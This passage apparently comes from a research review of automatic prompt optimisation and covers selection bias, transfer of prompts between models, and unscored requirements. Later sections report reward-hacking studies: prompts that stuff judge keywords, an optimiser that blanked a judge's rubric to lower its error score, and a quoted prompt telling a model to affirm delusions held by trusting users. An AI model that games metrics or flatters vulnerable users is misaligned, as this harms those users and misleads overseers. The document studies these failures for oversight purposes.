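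Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) calls it context overfitting when it comes from trying many prompts or sets of examples on the same questions. The paper's bound on the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of validation examples, and the paper proves that this rate cannot be improved. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to report results honestly after such a search. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts, then computes an uncertainty range that accounts for both the noise in the held-out scores and the effect of choosing a winner.

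### The best of 36 prompts

In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), Marchenko and Somov tested whether a whole set of optimised prompts did better than luck. They collected 25 prompts from optimisers such as APE, ProTeGi, EvoPrompt and GEPA, and added 11 versions of the seed prompt, each with one line changed. The target model, Gemma 3 12B, had to recognise toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies on comments mentioning each of eight groups of people.

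To estimate the largest gain that chance alone would produce, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times. In each sample, they subtracted every prompt's observed gain over the seed prompt, so that any remaining gain was due to chance, and recorded the largest. It averaged 2.7 points, more than the 1.9 points that the best of the 36 prompts had gained.

Worst-group accuracy is noisy because each group has only a share of the test examples and a different group can come last each time. On this dataset, though, accuracy over all the comments led to the same conclusion, with a best gain of 0.7 points when 0.8 was expected from chance.

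The same test can also confirm a gain. On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points. The expected gain from luck alone was 1.4 points, and only about 1% of the resamples did as well as the prompt. Worst-group accuracy can understate an improvement. On a third dataset, of toxic comments in six languages, one GEPA prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, which had been the lowest of the six, by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points.

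### GEPA on two current models

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, from October 2026, repeated GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which both reason at length before answering. The researchers ran both models on laptops and had Claude Opus 4.8 write the prompts. They compared the results with those of a one-line seed prompt, a prompt a person had written with the usual techniques, and SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice placed in the prompt. The tests used 500 questions from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

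| Test score | Seed prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.868 |

On mathematics, GEPA's gains of 5.6 and 7.6 points are too large to put down to chance. On HotpotQA, no method beat the one-line prompt. For Qwen, GEPA tried other prompts but returned the seed prompt, a good outcome because the two methods that changed the prompt lowered the score. SkillOpt raised Qwen's score on its own selection examples from 0.620 to 0.776 but lost 3 points on the test. One harmful SkillOpt edit told DeepSeek to include qualifying phrases, which led to answers like "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference answer was "8,211".

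This version of HotpotQA was easier than the one Agrawal and colleagues used. Each question came with ten paragraphs that included the two relevant ones, so the model didn't have to write search queries. The new result shows that a strong reasoning model reads supplied paragraphs well without special instructions, but it doesn't test GEPA on multi-step systems.

The researchers also checked where DeepSeek's gain on mathematics came from. With GEPA's prompt, the model got 18 problems right that it had failed before and failed 4 that it had got right:

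- In 12 of the 18, the original attempt had used up its limit of 4,096 tokens and left no visible answer. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the final answer in a box.
- In the other 6, the original answer was mathematically correct but in the wrong notation, such as 106 instead of 106°.

They found no case in which GEPA's prompt corrected a demonstrable mathematical error. The source of Qwen's gain is less clear. The number of unfinished requests was the same with both prompts, and 15 of the net 19 extra correct answers were in intermediate algebra.

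Qwen's new prompt also increased the average input from 163 tokens to 1,414. The model wrote shorter answers and finished 31% sooner, but it used 63% more tokens overall.

An earlier run of the Qwen experiment used a less reliable server for the whole search and test. On mathematics, GEPA's prompt scored 0.852 and the seed prompt 0.804, a gain of 4.8 points, compared with 7.6 in the later run. The two searches also found different prompts. GEPA's prompt therefore beat the seed prompt in both runs, but the size of the gain varied.

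### "Compile as Hypothesis"

Yang and Li object that optimisers usually return the best-scoring candidate without checking it against the prompt they started from. They treat every optimised prompt as a hypothesis, and compare it with the unoptimised one on the same questions on the same day. Their main target model was Qwen3.8 Flash. They used three business-style tasks (financial analysis, extracting terms from contracts and mathematics) and five public benchmarks, and tested four families of optimiser:

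- a search that treats a prompt as a set of parts, such as a role, constraints and an output format, and varies one part at a time
- the same search guided by a profile of the model's known weaknesses
- GEPA
- ESPO, which diagnoses failures, proposes rewrites grouped by strategy and uses repeated resampling to choose between them

None of the four gave a statistically significant gain on Qwen3.8 Flash. On financial analysis, GEPA changed the score by 0.0024, while rerunning the same prompt on the same day changed it by up to 0.007.

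Some searches lowered scores. When the search started from rules based on the model's profile, three of five runs on financial analysis ended with scores near 0.13, compared with 0.67 for the plain prompt. Starting from the plain prompt prevented this in all 12 runs. A developer can get the same protection with any optimiser by including the seed prompt in the final comparison.

Yang and Li explain the lack of gains by dividing headroom into three kinds:

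- **Knowledge headroom.** The model lacks facts or skills. On 30 test questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, all six versions of the prompt got 2 or 3 right. GEPA had added sensible rules about chemical notation and physics, but they didn't help. On 190 GPQA questions it accepted no edit in 28 rounds.
- **Physical headroom.** The model lacks room. With output limited to 150 tokens, the financial score fell to 0.15, and no optimiser improved it.
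- **Protocol headroom.** The model knows the answer but presents it in the wrong form or misreads the instructions. Yang and Li say that this is the kind a prompt can fix.

The division helps in deciding whether to start a search, but the evidence for it is uneven. The experiments designed to separate the three kinds covered only knowledge and physical limits, so they show more clearly where prompts fail than where they succeed. The boundary is also not firm. DeepSeek ran out of tokens on 12 mathematics problems, which sounds like a physical limit, but GEPA solved them with a prompt telling the model to write less. Such a prompt can stop a model from wasting tokens, but it can't help if the answer itself is too long to fit.

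GPT-6 was the exception. GEPA raised its score on financial analysis from 0.704 to 0.844, a gain of 0.14, where the other kinds of search had found no improvement. (One passage of the paper gives the final score as 0.891, which does not match the stated gain.) The new prompt included a section of style rules that closely followed the scoring program's criteria, such as a required template for the summary. GEPA derived these rules from feedback that broke down each failed answer by criterion. When Yang and Li deleted the section, the score dropped to 0.809, so about 0.035 of the gain came from reconstructing the rubric and the remaining 0.105 from clearer instructions about the task, such as the order of the calculations. On the same task and model, ESPO rejected all of its candidates and stayed at 0.702.

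The evaluation sets were very small. By default, Yang and Li used 5 examples for the search, 8 for validation and 20 for the final test, while GEPA's original experiments typically used 150 for training and 300 for validation. With 20 test questions, one extra correct answer adds 5 points to the score, and five examples give an optimiser little to learn from. The GPQA result, based on 190 test questions, is better evidence that the model had little room to improve. The results on the business tasks fit that view, but they don't rule out that a larger search would have found something. The same caution applies to the GPT-6 gain and its division into two parts.

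### When a search can tell prompts apart

A search can fail even when better prompts exist, if random variation in the answers hides the differences between prompts. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, show how to measure this. Suppose a search compares $N$ prompts on one question and samples $M$ answers with each. If prompt $n$ leads to a correct answer with probability $p_n$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, the expected variance of the measured scores is the sum of two parts:

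$$V_{\text{chance}} = \frac{N-1}{N^2 M}\sum_{n} p_n(1-p_n), \qquad V_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(p_n-\bar p)^2.$$

The first part comes from chance in the answers, and the second from real differences between the prompts.

Suppose a search scores four prompts on 100 answers each. If their true probabilities of a correct answer are 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the real differences contribute 0.0002 to the variance of the scores and chance contributes about 0.0019, so the ranking is mostly luck. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the real differences contribute 0.05 and chance 0.0015, and the search will easily find the best prompt.

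Gao and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the prompts and how much from chance. They tested 16 prompts on two benchmarks, with Qwen3-4B as the target model and 128 answers per question. On IFBench, the prompts differed in how well they worked, but on AIME problems most of the variation came from chance. GEPA's results followed the same pattern. It raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1%, but on AIME 2025 it scored 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for the base model.

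Adding more questions reduces the score differences between prompts that arise by chance, but on AIME it also reduced the real ones. A prompt that helps with one problem can hurt on another, so prompts score about the same on average over a large, varied set. On IFBench a good prompt tended to help with most questions, so adding more did not have this drawback.

Their method, p1, therefore trains on the few questions that best separate good prompts from bad. They used reinforcement learning to train a second copy of the model to write prompts, and compared training on all 30 problems from AIME 2024 with training on selected ones:

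| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.0 | 54.4 |
| GEPA | 46.9 | 54.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on all 30 problems | 47.2 | 54.6 |
| p1, best pair of problems | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| p1, second pair | 50.1 | 57.2 |

The best prompt asked the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, while GEPA's prompt contained advice about particular geometry problems. The gains of 7 and 8 points show that a better prompt could still help this model on AIME. Running only GEPA, or only the training on all 30 problems, would have led to the conclusion that no prompt could.

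The results depend on which problems are chosen, however. Training on a single problem gave 47.8% in one case and 45.0% in another, and p1 did worse than GEPA on IFBench. Selecting problems also takes a lot of computation. Measuring the two kinds of variance on AIME took $16 \times 30 \times 128 = 61{,}440$ answers, about fifteen times GEPA's average budget per task in its original experiments with Qwen3 8B. Qwen3-4B is also a small model with plenty of room to improve on AIME, unlike a model that already solves every problem.

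### Moving a prompt to another model

Marchenko and Somov ran the clearest test of transfer. They took four of their optimised prompts that had significantly raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on its weakest group and tried them on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. With the seed prompt, these two models were about as accurate as Gemma. None of the four gains carried over. An APE prompt for MultiNLI significantly lowered both models' accuracy, and a GEPA prompt significantly lowered GPT-4o mini's.

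Selection noise alone would not explain why these prompts did harm on another model. If their original gains had been pure luck, their gains there should have been close to zero. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the optimisers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's errors. For example, an instruction that corrects one model's tendency to miss contradictions would make a model without that tendency report contradictions that aren't there.

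Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used a simplified version of GEPA to optimise prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2, then tried them on three other models. One task was to write algebra proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, and the other was GPQA. The table compares the optimised prompt with the better of two hand-written ones. The published percentages correspond to 36 questions per task:

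| Correct out of 36 | Algebra, hand-written | Algebra, GEPA | GPQA, hand-written | GPQA, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 36 | 33 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 | 22 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 35 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 30 | 29 |

The optimised prompt did worse than a hand-written one on algebra with GLM 5 and on both tasks with Claude. Pandey and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts capture behaviour specific to DeepSeek. But each loss was by only one question, as was each of DeepSeek's gains, so these results are weak evidence for or against that explanation. Even the four extra proofs by GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance. The table mainly shows that hand-written prompts are hard to beat when a model already answers at least 33 of 36 questions correctly.

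Prompts seem to transfer better between related models. The best AIME prompt that Gao and colleagues found with Qwen3-4B also improved the larger Qwen3-30B. That prompt contained general advice on how to reason, which may also have helped it transfer.

### When the provider changes the model

A developer who uses an API can face the same problem without choosing to switch models. Yang and Li's 931-character prompt scored 0.873 and 0.886 on GPQA, but 0.650 when they ran it again 48 hours later. The two sets of answers agreed only 58% of the time, and 74 of the changes went one way and 6 the other, so random variation can't explain the drop. Yang and Li attribute it to a change on the provider's side. Later checks reproduced the original behaviour in all four cases.

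GEPA had found no better prompt for this task, so the prompt whose score collapsed was the unoptimised seed. Model updates can therefore also affect developers who never optimise their prompts. No controlled test has shown that updates lower the scores of optimised prompts more than those of plain ones. The transfer results suggest that they might, since an updated model may no longer have the tendencies that the prompt was written to correct.

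Yang and Li also found that a commercial service which routes requests to several providers had sometimes sent them to a different model during an outage. They excluded the five affected experiments. They now record the model's name in every response and stop the experiment if it changes. Without a similar check, a difference in results between last week's prompt and this week's may be due to a change of model.

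### The optimists' reply

Several independent replications found real gains on test questions. Chen's audit of GEPA measured average gains over the seed prompts of 10.9 points with GPT-4.1 mini and 11.4 with Qwen3 8B, although a simpler method did as well. Hu and Tang's results show that small validation sets can be misleading, but GEPA's real gain on TREC was still 19 points. Zhou and Cheng report gains of up to 11.2 points for their own variants of GEPA. Most of these searches began with a minimal prompt and a fairly small model. That supports the sceptics' view that such setups have the most room for improvement, but many products are built this way, because companies use small models to save money and often start from a quick draft.

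Optimists also argue that better formatting counts as much as other gains. If a program reads the model's output, a correct answer in the wrong notation or an answer that breaks off early is as useless as a wrong one. On this view, DeepSeek's 5.6-point gain on MATH-500 is worth having even though the model learned no new mathematics.

Public leaderboards usually give every model the same prompt. *Optimization before Evaluation*, by researchers at SAP and Stanford, examines what this means for companies choosing between models. It tested five models from 2024 on eight tasks, including internal ones such as extracting data from delivery notes. The researchers ranked the models with a standard prompt, then used TextGrad to optimise the prompt for each model separately and ranked them again.

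Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.23 over the eight tasks, where 1 means the rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Five models make ten pairs, so 0.23 means that about six pairs kept their order and four swapped. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place, ahead of three much larger closed models. The highest score on each task came from an optimised prompt. A company that chose a model by its score with the standard prompt would often have picked the wrong one.

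The rankings may have changed partly by chance. Each search ran only once, and when two models are close, rerunning the same prompts could also swap their places. On the task of routing users' requests, where the models already did well, the order hardly changed (tau was 0.95). The researchers did not test reasoning models, and the later replications suggest that those gain less from a new prompt. But even small gains can change which model is better. If two models are 2 points apart with a standard prompt, and optimisation would add 4 points to one and nothing to the other, a company can't tell which is better for its task until it has optimised the prompt for both and tested them on questions that neither search has used.

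## What optimisation does to behaviour that is not scored

Even when a gain holds up on new questions, it is a gain only in what the metric measures. A company's prompt may also require the model to cite its sources, reply in a format that other software can read, or decline a question when it lacks the information. If the metric checks only whether answers are correct, a search can end with a prompt that scores well but breaks these requirements. If the metric has a flaw, a prompt that exploits it can score higher than one that makes the model do the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

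Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, accept that prompt optimisers do this but see an advantage over training the weights. When reinforcement learning teaches a model a bad habit, it spreads the habit across billions of weights that nobody can read. A prompt is text, so a developer can look for the bad instruction and delete it.

### Requirements that the metric leaves out

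Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. They preregistered the study, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the target model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the prompts, and each search could call the target model at most 500 times. On HotpotQA, the seed prompt had one sentence for each of four requirements:

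- Reply with a single JSON object (a text format that programs can read) and nothing else.
- Cite the titles of the paragraphs that support the answer, using only titles from the input.
- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the paragraphs don't contain enough information.
- Keep the answer to 20 words.

The optimisers received only the score for correct answers. Ordinary code checked the four requirements, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement. For each requirement, Han and Kim counted the test questions on which the optimised prompt broke a rule that the seed prompt had kept (new violations) and the questions on which the reverse happened (repairs):

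$$\text{net regression} = \frac{\text{new violations} - \text{repairs}}{\text{all test questions}}$$

With 120 new violations and 20 repairs on 450 questions, the net regression is 22%.

All three optimisers broke requirements by the criterion set in advance, mainly on HotpotQA. The optimised prompts made the model slightly better at declining to answer on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which half the test questions have no answer. IFEval, which tests instruction following like the newer IFBench, left little room for improvement because the seed prompt already scored 90.8%.

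The HotpotQA losses turned out to have a single cause. Han and Kim had limited every reply to 200 tokens. The optimised prompts led the model to reason in writing before giving the JSON object, and many replies hit the limit before the object appeared. Their rule counted a reply without a readable object as breaking every requirement on citations, length and declining. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were replies of this kind. Han and Kim then ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

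| HotpotQA (%) | Output limit | Seed prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Correct answers | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Replies with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| Replies with no readable answer | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Net regression on citations | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
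| Net regression on citations | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 200 | 89.3 | 32.7 | 22.2 | 58.0 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 1,024 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 87.8 |

With more room, the optimised prompts cited slightly better than the seed prompt and declined about as often. These results give little support to the broad worry that optimising one score weakens everything else in the prompt. The optimised prompts also kept the key phrase of a requirement in 61 of 63 cases.

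Replies did meet one requirement less often at both length limits. The optimised prompts still asked for a JSON object and nothing else, but 26% to 62% of replies began with reasoning, compared with 3% for the seed prompt. The scoring program took the first JSON object it found in each reply, so the extra text lowered the score only if it pushed the answer past the limit. Software that expects only the object would have failed on every reply that began with reasoning. Han and Kim recommend reporting the share of unreadable and cut-off replies next to the main score.

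Although the searches also ran under the 200-token limit, they kept these prompts because reasoning gained more correct answers than the cut-offs lost. But the searches used only answerable questions, so the score did not measure how often the model failed to decline unanswerable ones.

Han and Kim also tried two simple ways to protect the requirements. The first rejected any candidate that was worse than the seed prompt on any requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimised candidates, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. Even the seed prompt failed this rule in three runs, because one or two replies changed when the model answered again. The second way gave a score of zero to any reply that broke a requirement. GEPA's prompts then produced valid JSON in 73.7% of replies instead of 19.2%, but correct answers fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt every time.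 Methods designed to optimise several goals at once might do better.

These results come from one target model, and a different model might be less inclined to reason before a structured answer. Each search tried only one to ten different prompts. Han and Kim estimate that the study could reliably detect only regressions of about 15 points or more. They chose the test with the larger limit after seeing the first results, and ran no significance tests on it. The seed prompt also distorted the format comparison, because more than 90% of its replies broke the JSON rule, usually by putting code-formatting marks around the object.

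### Prompts that exploit a flawed metric

When a language model does the scoring, an optimiser can raise the score by producing text that the model rates highly, without improving the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimisers on contract analysis, compliance checks and code reviews. One judge, which rated how well an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser's new prompt had the agent open every explanation with stock phrases full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. GEPA's reconstruction of the scoring rubric for GPT-6 was a milder case, since most of that gain came from clearer task instructions.

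Another search, meant to bring a judge's ratings of code from 1 to 5 closer to those of human experts, exploited an error in the scoring software. The optimiser model replaced the whole rubric in the judge's prompt with a placeholder. The judge then returned no ratings, and the software recorded each missing rating as a 3. Because the human ratings averaged close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the placeholder prompt until a person checked it. More generally, a search keeps whatever scores best, so corrupted feedback can steer it in the wrong direction.

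Wahi now has ordinary code check each proposed change before a language model reviews it, and the reviewer can't overrule a rejection. The code also reverses changes that lower the pass rate. In about fifty rounds, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also includes a test question with a deliberately absurd reference answer. An honest agent will fail it, so a perfect score suggests that something has gone wrong. These are one practitioner's reports on small test sets without a control group, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

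In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) asked GPT-4.1 whether optimised prompts gamed the evaluation criteria instead of meeting them. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from their own method. The gap may be real, but it is based on a language model's judgements, and the researchers were testing their own method against a competitor. TextGrad's prompts could also grow to 14.7 times their original length. In one case, TextGrad's version of an instruction was 4,002 characters long and their method's was 350, and both passed every time. A developer is more likely to overlook a bad instruction in the longer version.

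A prompt can usually change a model's behaviour less than training can, but whether this makes prompt optimisation safer depends on where the metric's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with a small calculation for an imaginary model that gives one of five answers and has a true average score of 0.31 out of 1. Training can shift the probabilities of the answers freely, but a prompt can shift them only to a limited extent and in a fixed pattern.

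In the first version of the example, the metric overrates two bad answers that the model rarely gives. The prompt raises their combined share from 4% of replies to about 39%, but its limits stop the model from giving only those answers. The best answer becomes the most common one, and the true score rises to 0.60. Training first raises the true score to 0.67, then shifts the model towards the bad answers until the score falls to 0.40. In the second version, the metric overrates the model's most common answer, which is worthless. A prompt can easily make that answer even more common, so the metric rises from 0.75 to 0.87 while the true score drops to 0.04. Real prompts don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows that a limited method is still dangerous when the metric's flaw rewards something the model already tends to do.

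### Reading the exploit in the prompt

Prompts from GEPA are ordinary text, unlike the token strings that AutoPrompt produces. Biddulph and Carroll tested whether this makes exploits easier to find. They built three tasks with deliberate flaws in the reward:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a piece of code that appears to check for answer D. The reward on those questions goes to the hinted answer.
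- **Selective flattery.** A user asks about a delusional idea, for example that a device in their body is transmitting their thoughts. Notes from earlier conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks what it says. The reward favours agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users a sensible reply.
- **Word chains.** The model has to link two words through common phrases and then list every reason why its links might be invalid. A language model grades the links after reading that list, so a model that admits flaws tends to lose points.

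The target model was Qwen3-30B, and three stronger models served in turn as the optimiser. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same target model with reinforcement learning on the same rewards. They then looked at the cases in which a model had used the exploit. For GEPA, a judge model decided whether the prompt described the exploit. For reinforcement learning, the judge read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Two people checked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with the judge on 88% of labels and with each other on 93%.

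One of the flattery prompts begins with the goal of maximising reward by working out the user's "trust profile" from the notes. It labels users who act on AI advice without checking it "Believers", and tells the model to open replies to them with "Absolutely" or "Yes", cite quantum physics or similar support, and never cast doubt on the belief. For "Skeptics", it tells the model to express sympathy, explain that there is no credible evidence, and recommend a doctor or therapist. With this prompt, the model agreed with 92% of trusting users. A reviewer would need no technical knowledge to see the problem in the prompt.

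Models trained by reinforcement learning rarely gave the user's trust as their reason for agreeing. Across the three tasks, when a model used the exploit often, the GEPA prompt was more likely to describe it than the trained model's reasoning was. The gap was largest on word chains. Among models that used the exploit in more than 60% of cases, the judge found it described in 93% of those cases for most GEPA prompts and in 1% for the trained models' reasoning.

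The 93% comes from searches in which Biddulph and Carroll told the optimiser model to look for exploits and write them into the prompt, because the models seemed reluctant to do so unasked. In the one word-chain run where ordinary GEPA found the exploit without this request, the figure was 32%. On the hinted questions, the request made almost no difference to how often prompts described the exploit.

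The choice of judge also matters, since a trained model's reasoning is often ambiguous. For example, one model wrote that the user believed the answer was A, then chose A without giving that as the reason. When Biddulph and Carroll replaced GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning samples but only 4% of the prompts. If Claude Opus 5 was right in every case, the figure for trained models that flattered most often would rise from 45% to about 75%. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that the prompts would still be clearly ahead.

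The design of the comparison also favours prompts, because a model can carry out all three exploits without any reasoning. Exploits that take several steps, such as cheating on a coding test, often require a model to plan in its written reasoning, and monitors that read this reasoning catch many of them. Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to be about as revealing as reasoning in such cases, not necessarily more.

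### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model sanitise the prompt, their term for removing only the instructions that produced the exploit. In one flattery prompt, the editing model deleted the section on trusting users and kept the advice for sceptical users, which now applied to everyone. In a prompt for hinted questions, only the answer format remained. On average, the flawed reward fell, the true score rose and the model used the exploit less often.

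For word chains they report how the result depends on what the editing model knows:

| Word chains | True score | Replies using the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA's prompt | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| Edited, with a description of the exploit | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| Edited, with only a general definition of cheating | 0.412 | 43.4% |

The true score is the average of chain quality and the share of replies with honest self-criticism. Chain quality, calculated from these figures, was about 0.25 before editing and 0.23 after the first kind of edit. The edit therefore left chain quality roughly unchanged, and the true score rose because honest self-criticism returned.

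The general definition failed because the editing model wasn't told that every user had asked for a critique, so it didn't flag instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". A reviewer therefore needs to know what users ask for as well as what the prompt contains. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

Deleting the main instruction sometimes left remnants that still encouraged the exploit. One edited prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model still copied answers from the grading code more often than it would have otherwise. Another still recommended words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience. The exploit became less common in these cases but did not disappear. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice such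 phrases, though they did not test this with readers who did not know about the exploit.

### Exploits that no instruction describes

Optimisation doesn't favour adding instructions for what the target model already does. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, users asked for a "ruthlessly critical eye" but not for a list of flaws. The model rarely criticised its own work under any prompt, so GEPA's prompts didn't need to discourage it. Some of them combined a ban on weak links with a requirement that every chain be three words long. Each rule looks harmless on its own, but when the model couldn't follow both, it typically used a weak link without mentioning the weakness.

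Prompt search can also miss an exploit that reinforcement learning finds. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning used roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the target model. Without the request to look for exploits, only one GEPA run on the flattery task and one on word chains produced a prompt that led the model to use the exploit in more than 60% of cases. An optimised prompt that does not use an exploit is therefore weak evidence that the reward has none.

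One remedy is to show the optimiser model some replies from a model already trained on the same reward. On word chains, this raised the flawed reward by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other two tasks, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The method could help developers who want a readable account of what a trained model has learned. Developers can also shorten a prompt before reviewing it. Biddulph and Carroll cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter versions described the exploit as reliably as the originals.

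A readable prompt can still mislead a reviewer about how a model will behave. On some hinted questions, the prompt contained a clear instruction to repeat an earlier wrong answer, but the user asked the model not to rely on that answer, and the model often followed the user. More generally, Wahi points out that a short edit can change behaviour a great deal and a long one very little. A developer therefore has to test an edited prompt as well as read it.

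### Testing this on real training tasks

Biddulph and Carroll planted the flaws themselves, so they knew what to look for when they wrote the definitions for the judge and the editing model. Developers who build reinforcement learning tasks usually want to find flaws they don't know about. A realistic test would use tasks that a laboratory already uses for training, including coding tasks in which cheating takes several steps, and would keep the reviewers unaware of any known flaws.

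For each task, the researchers would train a model with reinforcement learning and run GEPA several times, since a single search may miss the exploit. One group of reviewers would read the optimised prompts, another would spend the same time on the trained model's reasoning and answers, and a third could use both. The researchers would count the real flaws each group found and the false alarms it raised, using a longer audit afterwards to establish which flaws were real. Some tasks should have no known flaw, because otherwise a reviewer who suspects every instruction would look successful.

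The next step would be to repair the flaws the prompts revealed and train a new model. If this model cheated less than one trained after repairs based on reasoning alone, readable prompts would have helped. If the trained models relied mostly on exploits that never appeared in any prompt, reading even clear prompts would add little to oversight.
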